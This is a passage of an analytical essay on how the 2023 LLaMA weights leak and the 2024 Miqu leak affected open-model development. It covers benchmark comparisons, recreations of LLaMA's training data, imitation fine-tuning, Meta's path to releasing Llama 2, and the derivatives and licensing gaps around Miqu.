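| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B scored higher than Falcon-40B by about eight points on the original program and seven on HELM. Even LLaMA-33B scored higher than Falcon-40B on both. In the discussion thread, users also blamed a fault in how EleutherAI's program split questions and answers into tokens, which seemed to affect only LLaMA and its derivatives. One user calculated that fixing it would raise LLaMA-65B's score to 63.7%. EleutherAI's contributors revised the program, and Hugging Face corrected the leaderboard.

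Fu ranked the models correctly but exaggerated the gap between them. Hugging Face objected that his program made the models write out answers, whereas the original compared probabilities. His score for Falcon-40B was lower than all three of Hugging Face's own. Falcon's developers, Almazrouei and colleagues, eventually rated it modestly too, reporting 57.0% on MMLU for Falcon-40B and describing it as slightly weaker than the unreleased 34B Llama 2, which had used nearly 70% more computation.

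The episode shows that lead times based on a single score can be unreliable. Falcon-7B also appeared to beat LLaMA-7B with the leaderboard's first program, but in Meta's tests of reading comprehension, Falcon-7B scored 36.0% and LLaMA-7B scored 58.5%.

### Copying the recipe instead of the files

RedPajama and OpenLLaMA needed the LLaMA paper but did not use Meta's weights. On 17 April, Willison's *RedPajama, a project to create leading open-source models* described an attempt by the company Together and several research groups to recreate LLaMA's training data from the sources listed in the paper. They published more than 1.2 trillion tokens 45 days after the leak.

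Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu at Berkeley then trained OpenLLaMA on this data. They followed the LLaMA paper's model design, training length and settings, but trained their own tokenizer. By early May they had a preview of the 7B model, trained on 200 billion tokens. They reported processing about 2,200 tokens per second on each Google TPU chip, so a trillion tokens would have taken about 126,000 chip-hours.

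The finished 7B model averaged 0.55 on Geng and Liu's 21 measures, compared with 0.53 for LLaMA-7B. That is closer to a tie than a win, because LLaMA-7B comes out ahead if two of the measures are removed. Geng and Liu also left out two tests on which their model did suspiciously well, in case its training data had included the answers. Still, a tie was enough to show that the LLaMA paper contained what a competent team needed to make another LLaMA-7B.

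MPT-7B used the paper's recipe less directly. MosaicML mixed parts of RedPajama with other public text and trained the model for 9.5 days on 440 A100s, at a cost of about $200,000. Unless MosaicML had early access to RedPajama, the whole run took place between 17 April and 5 May. The company said it built its four MPT-7B models in a few weeks, although it had spent two years developing the software.

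The leak may still have helped these projects indirectly. Willison saw the number of projects built on LLaMA as a sign of strong demand for an openly licensed alternative, and the leak accounted for some of those projects. If that demand persuaded Together to start sooner, then without the leak MPT-7B would have come out later, and the lead in the 7B class would have been longer than 63 days.

That doubt does not apply to Falcon. Almazrouei and colleagues began writing its training software in August 2022 and started training in December, before LLaMA was public. Even without the leak, an open model that beat LLaMA-13B in every one of Meta's test categories except code would probably have been available by late May to people with enough memory to run it.

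### When the lead time is a poor guide

A project that could have used MPT-7B gained at most 63 days from having LLaMA-7B early, however important the project later became. Work that needed the quality of LLaMA-65B gained at most 137 days. The leak saved no time for commercial products, for which MPT-7B was the first good base model.

These limits assume that the project's maker would have noticed the substitute and made the effort to use it. Llama.cpp, for example, was written for LLaMA's design, and MPT handles word order differently, so someone would have had to adapt the program first. A volunteer who joined in March out of excitement about LLaMA might also have lost interest by July. In that case the work would not have happened without the leak, and the leak's effect can't be measured in days.

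The differences between models sometimes favored the authorized ones. StoryWriter, one of MosaicML's four models, could read 65,000 tokens at a time, a month before SuperHOT extended LLaMA to 8,192. Falcon, like LLaMA, was limited to 2,048 tokens and marked position by rotating pairs of numbers, so Almazrouei and colleagues pointed out that kaiokendev's method of squeezing positions together could extend it too. A hobbyist interested in longer texts had two lawful models to work with before SuperHOT appeared, though LLaMA had a larger community to try the result.

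### How much the derivatives could do

The lead times above compare base models, so they would understate what the leak provided if cheap fine-tuning had turned LLaMA into something close to ChatGPT. That was the view in the Google memo and among the makers of several chatbots. Vicuna's makers, for instance, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on GPT-4's grading.

In May 2023, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. All but one of them had worked on Koala. They collected ChatGPT's answers from three public sources: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 from chat servers. They fine-tuned GPT-2, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B on varying amounts of this material, up to 150 million tokens. About 70 paid raters compared these models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's,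 without knowing which was which.

The raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern. But on tests of general knowledge, factual recall and programming, the fine-tuned models did no better than the LLaMA models they started from, and sometimes worse. The table gives their accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

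| Fine-tuning data | LLaMA-7B (%) | LLaMA-13B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT conversations on all subjects | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT questions and answers in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

The conversations taught the models to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most data did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself, when asked again, used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a fine-tuned model explained a machine learning method in ChatGPT's format, with a confident overview and a list of differences, but got the content entirely wrong. Raters who weren't experts or didn't look things up could easily miss such errors.

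The drop on Natural Questions may overstate the damage. The test accepts only exact answers, so a model trained to chat can lose points for how it phrases a correct answer. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged a tension between conversational training and this kind of test. Training on targeted examples also closed about two thirds of the gap between LLaMA-13B and ChatGPT, which shows that imitation works for a narrow task.

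By contrast, larger base models scored steadily higher. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers would gain most from better base models, since fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model already knows. Fu et al. (2023) reached a similar view that month in *Chain-of-Thought Hub*. They found that LLaMA-65B came close to code-davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, on reasoning tests, and they recommended work on base models and on training from human feedback.

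Other results from 2023 suggest that fine-tuning could do somewhat more than the imitation study found. In the LLaMA paper, Touvron and colleagues raised LLaMA-65B's MMLU score from 63.4% to 68.9% by briefly training it on FLAN-style instructions. A user in the leaderboard discussion measured 66.8% for the 65B Guanaco. Almazrouei and colleagues found that training data written by other models improved Falcon's benchmark results slightly and people's opinion of its answers considerably.

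Imitation has also worked better since then, with stronger models as both teachers and students. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model and greatly improved their mathematics scores. That fits the 2023 conclusion that broad imitation would need far more and better data than Alpaca or Vicuna had used.

Most of the ability in the LLaMA derivatives came from Meta's training. The chatbots' makers added a style of answering, which they could have added to MPT-7B or Llama 2 within days of either model's release. The release dates of those base models are therefore a fairly good guide to how long the derivatives as a group would have been delayed without the leak.

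### The gap between open and closed models since 2023

Open models still trailed the best closed ones after Llama 2. Its 70B version came within about a point of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on MMLU less than eight months after ChatGPT's launch. But it scored 29.9% on one programming test, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 was far ahead on both tests.

Estimates of the gap still vary with the task. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models were 5 to 22 months behind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a lag of about one year, using a 2025 Epoch AI index that combines 39 benchmarks into one scale. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the gap at four to eight months, using outside data.

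The institute's own tests from 2026 also point to a shorter gap, at least in cybersecurity. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The developers of both models published the weights themselves.

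## Whether the leak changed what Meta and others released

Calculating the lead time as 137 days assumes that the leak did not affect Meta's decision to publish Llama 2. If the leak helped persuade Meta, Llama 2's release date can't be used to work out how long people would have waited without the leak.

This matters most for LLaMA-65B, which had no earlier authorized substitute. If Meta had again limited its weights to approved researchers, the next substitute would probably have been Falcon-180B. The makers of Falcon-40B published that model in September, about six months after the leak. Falcon-180B took up 90 gigabytes even at 4 bits, so few hobbyists could have run it.

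### Meta's debate before the leak

Meta had given away much of its AI research for years. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) reports that when Zuckerberg recruited Yann LeCun in 2013 to lead a new AI laboratory, LeCun first asked whether the company would open-source its work. Zuckerberg told him not to worry, because the company already open-sourced its platform software. The laboratory, FAIR, later released PyTorch, most of the OPT models and, in November 2022, a model for scientists called Galactica.

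Users soon found Galactica citing papers that did not exist and writing offensive text in an authoritative tone, and Meta took down the public demonstration after three days. When someone asked why researchers had to fill in a form to get LLaMA, LeCun replied that the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face", according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*. His reply suggests that he saw the form as a concession to critics, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Meta had put OPT-175B behind a similar form six months before Galactica.

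The New York Times (2023) also reported a dispute inside the company. FAIR's researchers in Paris had nearly finished a model, then called Genesis, and wanted to open-source it. Meta's legal and policy teams objected, according to five people familiar with the discussion. The teams reminded Zuckerberg of the criticism the company had faced over hate speech and misinformation. Jennifer Newstead, Meta's chief legal officer, warned him that an open approach could attract regulators already focused on the company. Meta renamed the model LLaMA and released it to 4,000 outside researchers.

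If 4,000 is the final number of approvals, Meta granted about 4% of the 100,000 requests, and most applicants could get the weights only from the torrent or a repost. The Times may have meant only the first batch of approvals, though, because it places the 100,000 requests after the release.

GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* says Zuckerberg agreed with LeCun about open-sourcing the model despite the lawyers' warnings. The Times's account doesn't quite support that. Zuckerberg did tell LeCun in January that he was right, but LeCun's advice earlier that day had been to match OpenAI's technology and build an AI assistant. Meta then released LLaMA, but people had to fill out a form to request access. Some of its researchers were pressing for an open release before the leak but had not yet succeeded.

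### From the leak to Llama 2

Meta was training LLaMA's successor before the leak. The Llama 2 paper gives the training dates as January to July 2023. The leak therefore can't explain why Meta built Llama 2, but Meta still had to decide who could use it and on what terms.

The executives' public statements that spring don't show a sudden change of mind. In April, Joelle Pineau was still defending LLaMA's gated release, telling VentureBeat that the right level of access depended on how much harm a model could do. In May, LeCun said that "the platform that will win will be the open one" in a New York Times interview that the NZ Herald reprinted. He argued that consumers and governments would not embrace AI unless it was outside the control of companies like Google and Meta. But the article described even the gated LLaMA as open-source, so it is unclear whether he was calling for looser terms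 for the next model.

Court records suggest that Meta was discussing looser terms by then. In Kadrey v. Meta, a copyright lawsuit that authors brought over the company's training data, lawyers questioned Michael Clark, who testified for Meta, about an internal document titled "6/2 MZ LLaMA Commercial Release Follow-Up". In the *Video-Recorded 30(b)(6) Deposition of Michael Clark* (2025), he confirmed that "MZ" was Mark Zuckerberg and said that the document followed a few weeks of conversations about the release plan for Llama 2. Clark did not give the year, but only 2023 fits, so the talks must have been under way in May. The talks also covered legal details, since the document listed precautions about copyrighted training text, such as removing duplicates.

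Zuckerberg discussed the successor a few days later in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said Meta was mainly debating how to open-source it, though he did not promise to do so, according to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*. He also said that Meta had put off the question of commercial use for the first LLaMA, and that outsiders' more efficient code, such as llama.cpp, had made it cheaper for Meta to run its own versions. This is the best evidence from the time that Zuckerberg saw a benefit to Meta in outside work on LLaMA. However, he did not distinguish the leak from the release to researchers, so he may have expected the same benefit from approved users alone.

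In mid-June, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that companies would be able to use the next version. Llama 2 came out on 18 July, and *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) quoted Zuckerberg as writing that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress". In its announcement, Meta argued that outsiders would find and fix the model's problems and cited researchers' demand for the first LLaMA, but did not mention the leak. The omission is only weak evidence that the leak was unimportant, because a company would be unlikely to credit an unauthorized download in its own publicity.

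### The senators' letter

Meta had come under pressure to be less open. On 6 June, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating AI, but they thought companies could control centralized models better for now. They complained that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a note posing as someone's son and asking for money. They also hinted that the leak had suited Meta, since LeCun had described open models as key to Meta's commercial success.

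The senators sent Meta nine questions and gave it nine days to answer. They asked whether the leak had changed Meta's plans for sharing models, and whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through an API or a restricted environment instead. Zuckerberg declined to comment but told employees that week that Meta was still committed to an "open science-based approach", according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, saw the letter as an implicit threat to regulate open models. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company Together led the RedPajama project, called the letter misguided.

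Meta still published Llama 2 six weeks after the letter. The letter may have encouraged some of the precautions that came with the model, including outside testing, a guide to responsible use and a list of prohibited uses, but much of this was probably under way already. Within days of the letter, Zuckerberg told Fridman that most of the internal work on the new model was about safety, and Pineau later said that Meta had learned from Galactica to publish a guide. Meta also held back the 34B model to do more safety testing, which would have pleased the senators, though Meta gave lack of time as its reason.

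### What executives recalled later

LeCun has made the most direct claim that the leak mattered. In November 2024 he told Goldman that demand for the leaked model had surprised Meta's leaders. People wrote to him, Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, and LeCun summed up their message as "You have to open-source that stuff." Goldman reports that these messages led to weekly calls about whether to open-source the next model, and that Zuckerberg had decided by midsummer.

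LeCun took part in the decision, and his account offers a plausible way the leak could have influenced it. But he was speaking 16 months after the launch, when Llama looked like a success, and he had favoured openness all along. It is also unclear how much the messages contributed to the weekly calls. The New York Times reported that Zuckerberg had announced weekly executive meetings on AI in January, before LLaMA was released. Those may have been separate meetings, or open-sourcing may have been added to their agenda.

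Goldman's article also shows how the leak could have hurt the case for openness. Some executives asked how Meta could charge for something customers were used to getting free, and what would happen if somebody used the model for hacking. The criticism of Galactica and LLaMA made those worries harder to dismiss. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, compared the attempt to contain the first LLaMA to Swiss cheese. An executive who had seen access restrictions fail within a week could conclude that they were useless, or that the next model should never leave the company's servers.

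Joe Spisak, who led Meta's product management for generative AI, gave reasons for the company's release policy that did not rely on the leak. In Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*, recorded in July 2024, he said that Meta did not sell access to its models and had learned from PyTorch how quickly it could adopt outsiders' improvements. The main objection he recalled was that competitors would get the technology too.

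Spisak also described how Meta came to drop its rule against using a Llama model's output to improve other companies' models. Users had complained about such restrictions, and Meta's managers met with Zuckerberg many times before removing this one in Llama 3.1. This later case of outside demand changing Meta's terms makes LeCun's recollection more believable.

### How much of Llama 2's release the leak explains

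The argument that the leak caused the open release depends on LeCun's recollection and the order of events. The leak and the burst of projects that followed came between the gated release in February and the public release in July.

But other things had also changed. By June, companies could use MPT-7B and Falcon, so Meta had less to gain by withholding its own models. It had also put months of safety work into its chat models, which answered some of the objections to an open release. The leak may have been the deciding factor, but nobody at Meta is on record saying so in 2023.

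There is a good case that Meta would have published Llama 2 even without the leak. FAIR routinely shared its work, and Pineau still described this as its normal practice in 2024, in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Me, Myself, and AI Episode 908*. Meta also had business reasons. It made its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg did not want to depend on a rival's closed technology, as Facebook had depended on Apple's and Google's app stores. Habibi found that Google, Meta and Microsoft were more likely than other for-profit companies to publish models, which fits this explanation.

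An open Llama 2 was likely but not inevitable. Meta already had the habit of open release, and business reasons for it, in February, when it still chose a gated release. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that giving Llama away was hard to justify on economic grounds alone.

The leak could instead have changed when Meta published or what its license allowed. Training ended in July, and Meta published the model at most 17 days later. The leak could have caused a longer delay only if the base models were ready well before the chat versions or if it slowed the work itself. It is harder to limit how much the leak could have sped up the release, because without it Meta might have gone on debating into the autumn.

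The leak most plausibly made a difference to the license. LeCun remembered pressure from people who saw the beginnings of an industry and wanted permission for commercial use, which the leaked files lacked and Llama 2 gave. The rule for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, however, looks like a decision about competitors rather than a response to such requests. Fortune (2023) noted that the rule counted users in the month before the release, so it applied to companies that were already that large and not to those that might grow later.

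If the leak affected only the commercial terms, the 137 days are still a fair measure for hobbyists and researchers, who did not need to sell anything. For companies, the leak would have brought the legal right to build on a Llama model sooner. This is the most likely of the possible effects, but the evidence is thin. LeCun did not say that the messages changed the license in particular.

A Llama 2 release plan dated before 3 March 2023 would largely settle the matter. If Meta already planned public weights and a commercial license, the leak changed little. If it planned another research-only release, comparing that plan with the June document would show what had changed, and notes from the weekly calls might show why. The lawsuit has already revealed some of Meta's planning, so such a document could still emerge. Meta's answers to the senators would also help, since the senators asked directly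 about changes after the leak, though a company under political pressure has reason to choose its words carefully.

### Other developers

Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, told VentureBeat in June 2023 that the field would have progressed about as fast if Meta had never released LLaMA, because Falcon-40B was already available and was even better. But Hugging Face's leaderboard wrongly ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B at the time, which may have misled him. Falcon-40B also came out about 12 weeks after the leak, so LLaMA could have given the field a head start of that length even if he was right.

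Falcon's training began before LLaMA was public, so the leak was not the reason for building it. MosaicML sold tools and computing services for training models, so it had its own commercial reason to publish MPT-7B, a model customers could adapt. The clearest connection between LLaMA and MPT-7B is the RedPajama data, which did not depend on the leaked weights.

Google became more guarded in public. Two weeks after the memo about open models appeared, Zoubin Ghahramani, a Google vice-president of research, said that the company wanted "to think more carefully about giving away details or open-sourcing code", in the interview the NZ Herald reprinted. He was worried about misuse. That month, CNBC also reported leaked information about how much text Google had used to train its PaLM 2 model. Lucas Beyer, a Google researcher, wrote that such leaks lead to less openness over time, according to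 VentureBeat. Biderman had raised the same worry about LLaMA, though Beyer was talking about a leaked fact rather than leaked weights.

Google nevertheless published the weights of Gemma, a family of small models, in February 2024. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B had been available for months by then, so the fact that Gemma came after the memo and the leak is not evidence that either one prompted it.

Stanford researchers took down their public demo of Alpaca soon after launching it. Tatsunori Hashimoto, who led the project, said they had become concerned about misuse outside research. One researcher had gotten the chatbot to produce racist text and advice on disposing of a body. The team was reacting to its own system's output rather than to the LLaMA leak, and Stanford later published Alpaca's weights anyway, as a delta from LLaMA's.

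Mistral has the closest personal connection to LLaMA. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the LLaMA paper, left Meta and founded the company in 2023 with Arthur Mensch, a researcher from Google DeepMind. Spisak told Sequoia Capital that Lample and Lacroix's team officially worked on AI for mathematics and scraped together computing time at night to train the first LLaMA. Because of that experience, they did not need the leak to learn how to build a competitor.

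Mistral's later licensing shows that competition also put pressure on open developers. By July 2024, it was releasing its largest model under a research-only license. Spisak, who worked for a competitor, thought this made sense because other businesses had been using Mistral's open models to compete with it.

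## The Miqu leak and the alternatives already available

In January 2024, a Hugging Face user called Miqu Dev uploaded a leaked 70-billion-parameter Mistral model under the name miqu-1-70b. Testers soon ranked it among the best models anyone could download, but people built much less with it than they had with LLaMA. They already had good models they were allowed to use, and better ones arrived within 12 weeks.

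### Where Miqu came from

The upload appeared on or about 28 January, and an anonymous 4chan user posted a link to it the same day, according to VentureBeat. The original documentation, in miqudev's *miqu 70b*, is only 491 bytes long. It gives the prompt format, which is the one Mistral's models use, and warns users not to change the word-order settings.

Smol AI, a digest of online discussions, listed the main theories. Miqu might be a leaked copy of Mistral Medium, which Mistral sold only through its API. It might be an imitation trained on Mistral Medium's answers, or a fine-tuned Llama 2. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* explained that some people suspected Mistral itself of the leak because it had released Mixtral 8x7B,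 its best open model, as a torrent.

Miqu's files held some clues to its origin. LLaMA and Llama 2 use a constant of 10,000 in the formula that encodes word order. Miqu used 1,000,000, which slows most of the rotations that mark position and suits the model to texts of 32,000 tokens. Nexesenex, who wrote *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* on Hugging Face, knew of only one other Llama 2 family with that constant, Meta's Code Llama. He ruled out Code Llama by measuring perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. With both models compressed to about 2 bits, Miqu scored 4.3 on Wikipedia text and the 70B Code Llama scored 6.5.

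Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the leak on 31 January in a post that Dataconomy reproduced. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. A watermark is a hidden pattern that can help a company trace a copy, though Mensch did not describe this one. He wrote that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". As with LLaMA, many people outside the company may have had the file before one of them posted it.

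Mensch explained that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 to serve its first customers quickly. Retraining here means continuing the general training on a large amount of text, which changes a model much more than ordinary fine-tuning does. Mistral finished this stage on 27 September 2023, the day it released Mistral 7B and only 71 days after Meta published Llama 2. Miqu was therefore about four months old when it leaked.

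The Miqu leak gave the public an improved version of Llama 2, a model they already had. Meta had released Llama 2 under a license that let Mistral modify the weights and keep the result private. If Meta had limited Llama 2 to approved researchers, Mistral would have had to start from something else, and Miqu as people knew it would not have existed.

Mistral's response was also milder than Meta's. Mensch proposed an edit to the documentation in miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* repository, titled "Might consider attribution", and did not ask for the files to be removed. They stayed on Hugging Face, but he did not offer a license for them.

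### What the quantized files could and could not do

Miqu Dev uploaded three files: a 2-bit version of 25.5 gigabytes, a 4-bit version of 41.4 gigabytes and a 5-bit version of 48.8 gigabytes. A 16-bit version would have been about 138 gigabytes. All three files were in GGUF, the format that had replaced ggml in llama.cpp. Backyard AI's *Senku Full 70B* explains that programs based on llama.cpp can split a GGUF file between a computer's CPU and its graphics card. Anyone with enough memory could therefore run Miqu as soon as the download finished.

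Compressed weights work well for running a model because each step adds up thousands of products, and many of the rounding errors cancel. Training is harder because it consists of many small adjustments, which rounding can erase. Suppose a weight was originally 0.0313 and the compressed file can store only multiples of 0.004 in that block of weights. The file stores the weight as 0.032. If training then tries to increase it to 0.0321, the nearest value the file can store is still 0.032, so nothing changes.

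Converting the file back to 16 bits lets training make small changes to the weights but doesn't restore their original values. The converter multiplies 8 by 0.004 and stores 0.032 as an ordinary number, which training can then move to 0.0321, but the original 0.0313 is lost. The converted file is nearly three times as large as the 5-bit one but contains no more information about Mistral's weights.

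A user called 152334H published such a conversion on 30 January, according to Featherless AI's *miqu-1-70b-sf*. It rearranged the weights from the 5-bit file for PyTorch, which most training programs use. 152334H wrote in *miqu-1-70b-sf* that an earlier attempt by someone else had put some of the numbers in the wrong order. When 152334H gave the converted model and the 5-bit original the same request, their answers matched for 22 words before diverging. Even a tiny difference in the calculations can cause this, so it doesn't mean that one answer was worse. However, the converted model had at least one practical fault, as it sometimes failed to stop at the end of an answer.

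The lost precision mattered less than the file format, because QLoRA, a memory-saving method from 2023, keeps the original model at 4 bits during training anyway. The settings in ShinojiResearch's *Senku-70B-Full*, a Miqu derivative, show that its maker loaded the 16-bit conversion and the program compressed it to 4 bits again. A true 16-bit original would have avoided one round of rounding, but QLoRA would still have discarded most of its extra precision.

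People also compressed the files further. Even Miqu Dev's smallest version was slightly too large for a 24-gigabyte gaming card. Nexesenex made versions that fitted from the 5-bit file, using sample text to find which weights affected the output most and storing those more accurately. His 2-bit version had a perplexity of 3.68 on long passages (lower is better), compared with 3.86 for Miqu Dev's, although it came from a file that had already lost some precision. A version for 16-gigabyte cards was much worse, scoring 78% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short text, compared with about 87% for his 2-bit version.

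### How good Miqu was

The early results came from many people using different programs, so the table is only a rough guide.

| Test | Miqu | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 75.5% | Llama 2 70B: 68.9% |
| HellaSwag (sensible endings) | 88.6% | Mixtral 8x7B: 87%; GPT-4: 95% |
| HumanEval (programming) | About 61% | Llama 2 70B: 29.9% |
| EQ-Bench (judging emotions) | 83.5 | Mistral Medium lower; GPT-4 higher |
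| Hugging Face's harder leaderboard (average) | 28.8 | Llama 3 70B Instruct: 36.7 |

EQ-Bench attracted the most attention. It tests how well a model judges the strength of various emotions felt by characters in a dialogue. TechBriefly (2024) quoted a post by an X user called N8 Programs, who ran the benchmark on Miqu at home and got 83.5, higher than every model except GPT-4. The user also pointed out that EQ-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.97 with MMLU scores.

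That correlation is weak evidence that the test ranks the best models correctly. A test that separates weak models from strong ones will correlate closely with other tests even if it puts the top five in the wrong order. The first version of EQ-Bench had only 60 questions, so a few answers could change a model's rank. The result was also odd because Miqu beat Mistral Medium, which Mistral was selling while it described Miqu as old.

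Other tests placed Miqu slightly lower. A tester quoted by Second State, a company that makes software for running models, put it just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's answers in short conversations. The same tester reported about 61% on HumanEval, twice Llama 2 70B's score, although that figure is for a base model and Miqu had been tuned to follow instructions. The Decoder reported that Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral in most of the community's early tests.

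The MMLU results again depended on the testing program. Hugging Face's leaderboard gave the converted model 75.5%, and 152334H's own run gave 74.0%. Nexesenex got only about 50%, even from a 3-bit version, but his program scored answers differently and he used just 313 questions. The 70B Code Llama had scored 36% when he tested it the same way, so his figures are useful for comparing Miqu with other models he tested, but not with models tested by other people.

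*Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that Hugging Face replaced the tests on its leaderboard in mid-2024 because many models were reaching high scores and some had probably seen the questions in training. On the new, harder tests, the converted Miqu scored about eight points below Llama 3 70B Instruct. Faults in the conversion could explain some of that gap. Still, the result suggests that Miqu was a good model for early 2024 but well short of GPT-4 in general ability, whatever its score on EQ-Bench.

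### What people made from it

| Derivative | Date (2024) | How its makers produced it |
|---|---|---|
| MiquMaid v1 | 31 January | Quick trial of fine-tuning |
| MiquMaid v2 | 5 February | Fine-tuning for role-play |
| Senku | 6 February | Fine-tuning with QLoRA |
| Miquliz 120B | By 7 February | Alternating layers from Miqu and another model |
| Midnight Miqu v1.0 | 29 February | Blending with an earlier role-play model |
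| Midnight Miqu v1.5 | 11 March | Blending v1.0 with another fine-tuned model |

Two hobbyists, Undi and IkariDev, published the first MiquMaid on the day of Mensch's confirmation, one day after the 16-bit conversion. Featherless AI's *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) describes it as a quick training run to see how well Miqu could be fine-tuned. Their second version used several sets of role-play and conversation data, according to Featherless AI's *MiquMaid-v2-70B* (2024). Undi and IkariDev's *MiquMaid-v3-70B* describes the third as a combination of the earlier versions and other people's Miqu derivatives, including Midnight Miqu.

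Senku's maker trained this Miqu derivative on SlimOrca, a public collection of instructions and answers, and reported a score of 85.09 on EQ-Bench, calling it the first model with open weights to pass GPT-4 there. But fine-tuning did not improve Miqu much overall. Senku averaged 75.4 on the older Hugging Face leaderboard, compared with 76.6 for the converted Miqu. Changing the prompt format lowered Senku's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 77.2% to 71.0%, a larger difference than that between Senku and Miqu on most of the leaderboard's tests.

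Miquliz required no training. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Miqu has 80. Wolfram Ravenwolf took overlapping groups of 15 or 16 layers from Miqu and from lzlv, another 70B model, and stacked them alternately to make a 137-layer model with about 120 billion parameters. The full recipe is in wolfram's *miquliz-120b-GGUF*. He also made larger models by repeating Miqu's own layers. In wolfram's *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, the middle layers appear twice.

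Midnight Miqu was also a merge, but it kept the original size. Its maker, sophosympatheia, blended each Miqu weight with the corresponding weight from Midnight Rose, a role-play model. According to Featherless AI's *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0* (2024), the blend kept Midnight Rose's writing style and gained Miqu's ability to handle long texts. Version 1.5, dated 11 March in Featherless AI's *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* (2024), added weights from a model called Tess. On the harder leaderboard, it scored higher than the converted Miqu for following instructions (61.2 against 51.8) but lower on average (25.2 against 28.8).

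Most of these projects continued work that their makers or others had started before the leak. Sophosympatheia had already made Midnight Rose. Ravenwolf modelled Miquliz on Goliath 120B, an earlier model made by stacking layers in the same way. Without Miqu, the makers could have continued with Llama 2 and its derivatives, though the results would probably have been somewhat worse.

Miqu had few derivatives. The page for 152334H's conversion eventually listed 102: 25 fine-tuned models, 50 merges, 13 add-ons and 14 quantized versions. That count omits models whose makers did not name the conversion as a parent, and many models made from other Miqu derivatives. But LLaMA probably had between one and two thousand descendants after four and a half months, when Hugging Face was much smaller and the tools were new.

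Miqu attracted more attention than use. A later Hugging Face listing showed 985 likes for the leaked files and 712 downloads in a month. A compressed Mixtral derivative in the same list had 136 likes and about 5,100 downloads. Ravenwolf's own list of models shows 611 monthly downloads for a compressed version of the second Miquliz and only about ten each for most of his other Miqu models. These later figures don't cover the first few weeks, when interest was highest. Sophosympatheia's original repository for Midnight Miqu v1.5 had 159 likes when other users were already copying it.

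### Research, products and the missing license

No well-known research method appears to have depended on Miqu, and it has no counterpart to QLoRA or the methods for extending LLaMA's context. Researchers had little reason to choose it. Mistral had not described the training data, so nobody could check whether the model had seen the test questions. An unexpected result might have come from either Mistral's training or the conversion. A university also could not be confident that sharing a modified version was lawful.

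Users in the discussion on miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* page raised the legal problem almost at once. One wrote that without a license "we can't use it legally", and another asked whether Llama's terms applied. A third asked Mensch to open-source this version, which Mistral did not do, arguing that outsiders could do other parts of the work but could not afford to train competitive base models. LeCun remembered receiving similar messages after the LLaMA leak.

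Miqu had no license, and the makers of derivatives dealt with this in various ways. Senku's maker released the training changes separately, without conditions, and left users to decide about the rest. Two engineering students merged Senku with Miqu and labelled the result Apache 2.0, a permissive license they had no right to grant, according to Featherless AI's *ECE-TW3-JRGL-V1* (2024). Another derivative's license file, hosted by Hugging Face, points back to Miqu's nonexistent license. 152334H attached terms that banned merging, but the page later listed 50 merges.

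Ravenwolf argued that machine-made weights cannot be copyrighted, so nobody could restrict their use. Courts had not settled that question, so a company building on Miqu would have been taking a risk. Sophosympatheia was more careful. In the documentation for Midnight Miqu v1.5, as copied by dchh88 in *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5*, Sophosympatheia described all Miqu derivatives as "only suitable for personal use" and added that Mistral "has been cool about it so far".

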